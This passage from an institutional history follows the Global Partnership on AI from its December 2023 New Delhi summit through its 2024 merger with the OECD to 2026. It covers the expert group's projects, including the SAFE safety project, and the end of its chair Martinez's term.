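GPAI held its next summit in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December 2023, as India prepared to take over from Japan as leader of the Council. More than 22,000 people took part, over 15,000 of them online, according to India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), which appears to reproduce an Indian government press release. The experts needed the ministers there to approve SAFE and provide sponsors for their other new projects.

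### The ministers' declaration

In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers applauded the MEG's contributions and committed to adopting relevant projects, as the experts had asked. This went further than their declaration in Tokyo. But they let each government choose projects that suited its own priorities, and named no project, sum or deadline.

The ministers also praised efforts to bring Members and experts closer together, including the Montreal workshop. They thanked India, the Secretariat, the support centres and the Executive Council for these efforts, but not the MEG or its chair. In her letter, Martinez had described the workshop as something she had finally accomplished as part of her mandate.

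India's main aim for its year as leader was fairer access to what AI research needs, such as computing power, good data, algorithms and software. The ministers supported this aim, which was close to what the experts had recommended at the Town Hall. The ministers also made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI. This suited Martinez's farming project, but India had its own reasons for wanting it. In his opening speech, Prime Minister Narendra Modi named agriculture as one of the sectors in which India would promote AI.

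The ministers approved a support centre in Tokyo on the same day as the declaration, though they did not mention it in the text. Japan had proposed the centre to support projects on generative AI and help put the Hiroshima Process into practice, according to *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) by NICT, a Japanese research institute for communications technology. NICT opened the centre on 1 July 2024. SAFE was also approved at the meetings in India as a project for the centre to support, according to a November 2024 presentation by the centre.

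Little is known about what Martinez did in New Delhi. According to India Education Diary, she sat on the jury for a set of AI awards and joined seven other experts on a panel about the Innovation and Commercialisation group's work. The panel concluded that people designing AI systems should consider regulation, intellectual property and contract terms, but the article does not record who said what. CEIMIA reported that ergoCub, one of the teams honoured at the awards ceremony, had been through a mentoring programme run by the Responsible AI group. Because Martinez chaired the MEG and sat on the jury, the award is weak evidence that the programme worked.

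### The plan for 2024

In GPAI's 2023 report, the experts had proposed 25 projects for 2024. Thirteen continued from 2023 and twelve were new: SAFE, the five ideas from Montreal, four projects on the future of work, one on repositories of public algorithms and one on digital ecosystems for communities. All twelve new projects needed money beyond the basic budget that Canada and France provided, so almost half of the plan depended on finding sponsors.

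SAFE found one in Japan. GPAI is not known to have published a list of which of the other eleven did. The OECD's archive, *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*, has a section for 2024 projects, so that group kept working, but some of its projects were continuing and already had funding.

The GPAI Academy, still a proposal in June 2024, now exists mostly in name. The three support centres list an academy among their four main activities and describe it as a hub for training programmes and educational material, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. None of the seven projects they highlight for 2026 matches the plan from Montreal. The closest is a programme for student communities, which began in 2021, two years before the workshop.

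### Why GPAI joined the OECD

The ministers promised in New Delhi to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but less than seven months later they merged it with the OECD's AI work. When they made the promise, the agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat was due to expire at the end of December, and talks on a new one had already failed. Members extended the old agreement by six months and formed a working group to find a lasting solution.

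The group offered two options in March 2024. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership and approved the final proposal on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to object. The Secretariat, whose staff already worked at the OECD, had written the proposal at Members' request, and it was the main document in favour of a permanent home there.

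In that proposal, GPAI (2024) gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Cost.** Members were paying €54,000 each towards the Secretariat. In the new partnership, those that did not already contribute to the OECD's core budget would pay €20,000 a year.
- **Duplication.** GPAI and the OECD had separate expert networks and overlapping secretariats working on the same subject.
- **Equal footing.** Six GPAI countries, including India, were outside the OECD. They would have the same say as OECD countries in every decision, and their citizens would become eligible for jobs in the Secretariat.

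The third point addressed a worry, since India was leading a partnership that was about to move into an organisation India did not belong to. Members would decide by consensus, so India could block a decision as easily as the United States could. The ministers repeated the promise of equality in the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration*, which GPAI (2024) issued at a second New Delhi summit on 3 and 4 July. The partnership began with 44 countries, according to OECD (2024).

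### Was GPAI useful before the merger?

The main outside assessment, *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) from the American think tank Brookings, was harsher than the proposal. It argued that GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and mission. It also said Canada and France had controlled the substantive work through the centres in Montreal and Paris, which left other Members with little sense of ownership. That criticism is fair in practice because, although GPAI's rules gave all the governments a say in approving projects, the experts depended on the two centres for staff and on the two countries for their basic budget.

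The commentators wrote that GPAI had attracted Members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover and slowed the early work. Britain and Singapore had paid for projects at the Montreal centre, though few other Members did, so the commentators went too far in thinking it nearly impossible for one government to give money to another government's centre.

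Their most serious criticism was that GPAI's mission was confused. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy and GPAI would provide practical tools. The commentators said this misunderstanding had frustrated experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Martinez took these governments' side when she promised solutions "beyond policy", but the work she promoted in those terms included a proposal for a law, so the confusion persisted under her.

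The best defence of GPAI's output comes from the activity report of CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, which counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects and classed 34 of them as applied, real-world work. It also counted 203 international partnerships, 35 of them with organisations in low- and middle-income countries. CEIMIA was reporting on its own work, not replying to Brookings, and its count does not show that anyone needed what the experts made. But the Brookings commentators did not review the projects and gave no count, so their word "dearth" is a judgement.

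They did praise GPAI for almost doubling its membership and called this its most demonstrable success. The growth was mainly the work of diplomats and did little to make the experts better known. Rajiv Bhatia, a former Indian ambassador, wrote approvingly of the December summit in Gateway House's *New Delhi’s quest for AI collaboration* (2023) but mentioned no expert projects.

Brookings expected the merger to solve all three problems. The merger gave the Secretariat a steadier budget, because the OECD's core funds now supply most of it. But the support centres still rely on their own governments, and their projects still need outside sponsors.

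### What changed for the experts

The new partnership has three governing bodies. Ministers still meet as the Council. Officials from every member meet at least twice a year as the Plenary, which approves the work programme, the budget and publications. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions but cannot make any itself.

As part of the merger, GPAI also combined the MEG with the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) to form a new Expert Community. ONE AI had advised the OECD on matters such as how to define and classify AI systems. The Expert Community has more than 240 members, including officials who run their countries' AI strategies. Governments nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of regions, disciplines and gender. The proposal did not keep the old rule that let anyone with relevant expertise apply.

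The experts gained regular access to governments. The co-chairs of their working groups attend the Plenary and sit on the Steering Group, where they can propose projects and raise new issues about once a month. This is close to the quick channel to governments Martinez had asked for in her letter.

In return, the experts lost the power they had on the old Steering Committee to block contested decisions. Their representatives can speak in the Plenary but not vote.

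The experts also have less freedom to publish under GPAI's name. The Secretariat now consults them but drafts the reports itself, and the Plenary must approve a report before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Experts can still publish independently under a related brand if they give governments three weeks to comment, but the partnership's budget does not pay for that work. Martinez said in Kyoto that experts "serve at the pleasure of the members", which fits this arrangement better than it fitted the MEG.

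### The end of her chairmanship

Martinez's second year as chair would normally have run until late 2024, but the merger removed the post before then. In the June proposal, GPAI gave seats on the temporary Steering Group to the working group co-chairs and the support centres, but none to a chair of the whole expert group. The proposal did not mention Martinez or specify when her term would end.

Her chairmanship therefore probably ended with the merger in July 2024, after about twenty months. It ended no later than November, when the new Plenary and Expert Community held their first meetings in Paris. A speaker agency still listed her as chair in 2026, well over a year after the post had ceased to exist.

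### What became of SAFE

Martinez stayed on as an expert and led SAFE with Cyrus Hodes, another community member. Its experts held their first full meeting online on 10 October 2024. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024), they divided the work into three tracks: the technical safety of large language models, the data that goes into them, and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

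The team presented results at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That June, the Tokyo centre exhibited a toolkit from the project at its host institute's open days. As the centre explained in *Exhibiting at NICT Open House 2025*, the toolkit gives policymakers, researchers and developers a structured overview of the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them.

The main report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), followed in September. Martinez led the work and was one of its six authors, along with Alistair Knott from the detection project. The report's title corresponds to the first two of the three tracks.

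SAFE is the clearest case of an idea from her time as chair that found a sponsor and led to finished work. More than two years after the experts proposed it, it had produced a toolkit and a report, but there is no sign that it became the standing advisory team they had planned.

The report's official status is also unclear. The Tokyo centre called SAFE "a direct OECD project" in *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). But according to a notice in the report, members of GPAI and the OECD did not have to approve it, because the experts had planned it before the merger, and readers should not take it as the members' position.

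### What remains of the partnership

Ministers met in Belgrade in December 2024 for the first summit since the merger. Their declaration confirmed GPAI as the official name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024). They also supported Serbia's continued effort to build consensus on the new model, which suggests that members had not settled every question in July. They promised further work on jobs, data governance, intellectual property and sustainable agriculture, all of which the MEG had covered in its projects.

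The Innovation Workshop has lasted better than most of what Martinez promoted. She had wanted one every year, so that experts and officials could check their plans against current needs. The centres held a second in Paris in May 2024 and a third in Tokyo on 28 and 29 May 2025. According to ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*, more than 170 people from 41 countries took part in Tokyo, compared with 18 countries in Montreal. Of the Tokyo participants, 44% were officials and 12% came from Africa, a region with very few experts in the MEG.

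The participants worked on AI in developing countries, on making national and international rules compatible, on languages and cultures that AI serves poorly, and on open-source AI. They proposed, among other things:

- "living labs" to collect and share examples of AI that works in practice
- a detailed map of how the main governance frameworks overlap and conflict
- a consortium to build datasets for neglected languages and test whether AI systems respect different cultures
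- a review of the tools available for using open-source AI safely

The centres reported the results to the Plenary that June. Two of the ideas, the living labs and the work on languages and cultures, became projects in the centres' 2026 plan. Their adoption is better evidence of the workshop's value than Montreal's 44 initiatives and high rating, although both projects are too new to have shown results.

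By 2026, the experts' projects were a small part of what ministers discussed. The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. According to GPAI's summary (2026), ministers called the merger a success and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Most of the priorities they listed were OECD-style analysis and data, such as tracking national AI policies, measuring computing capacity and studying AI agents. They also wanted to make the Hiroshima reporting framework easier to use and to examine AI's effects on agriculture. The three support centres reported on their pilot projects, competitions and work with young people.
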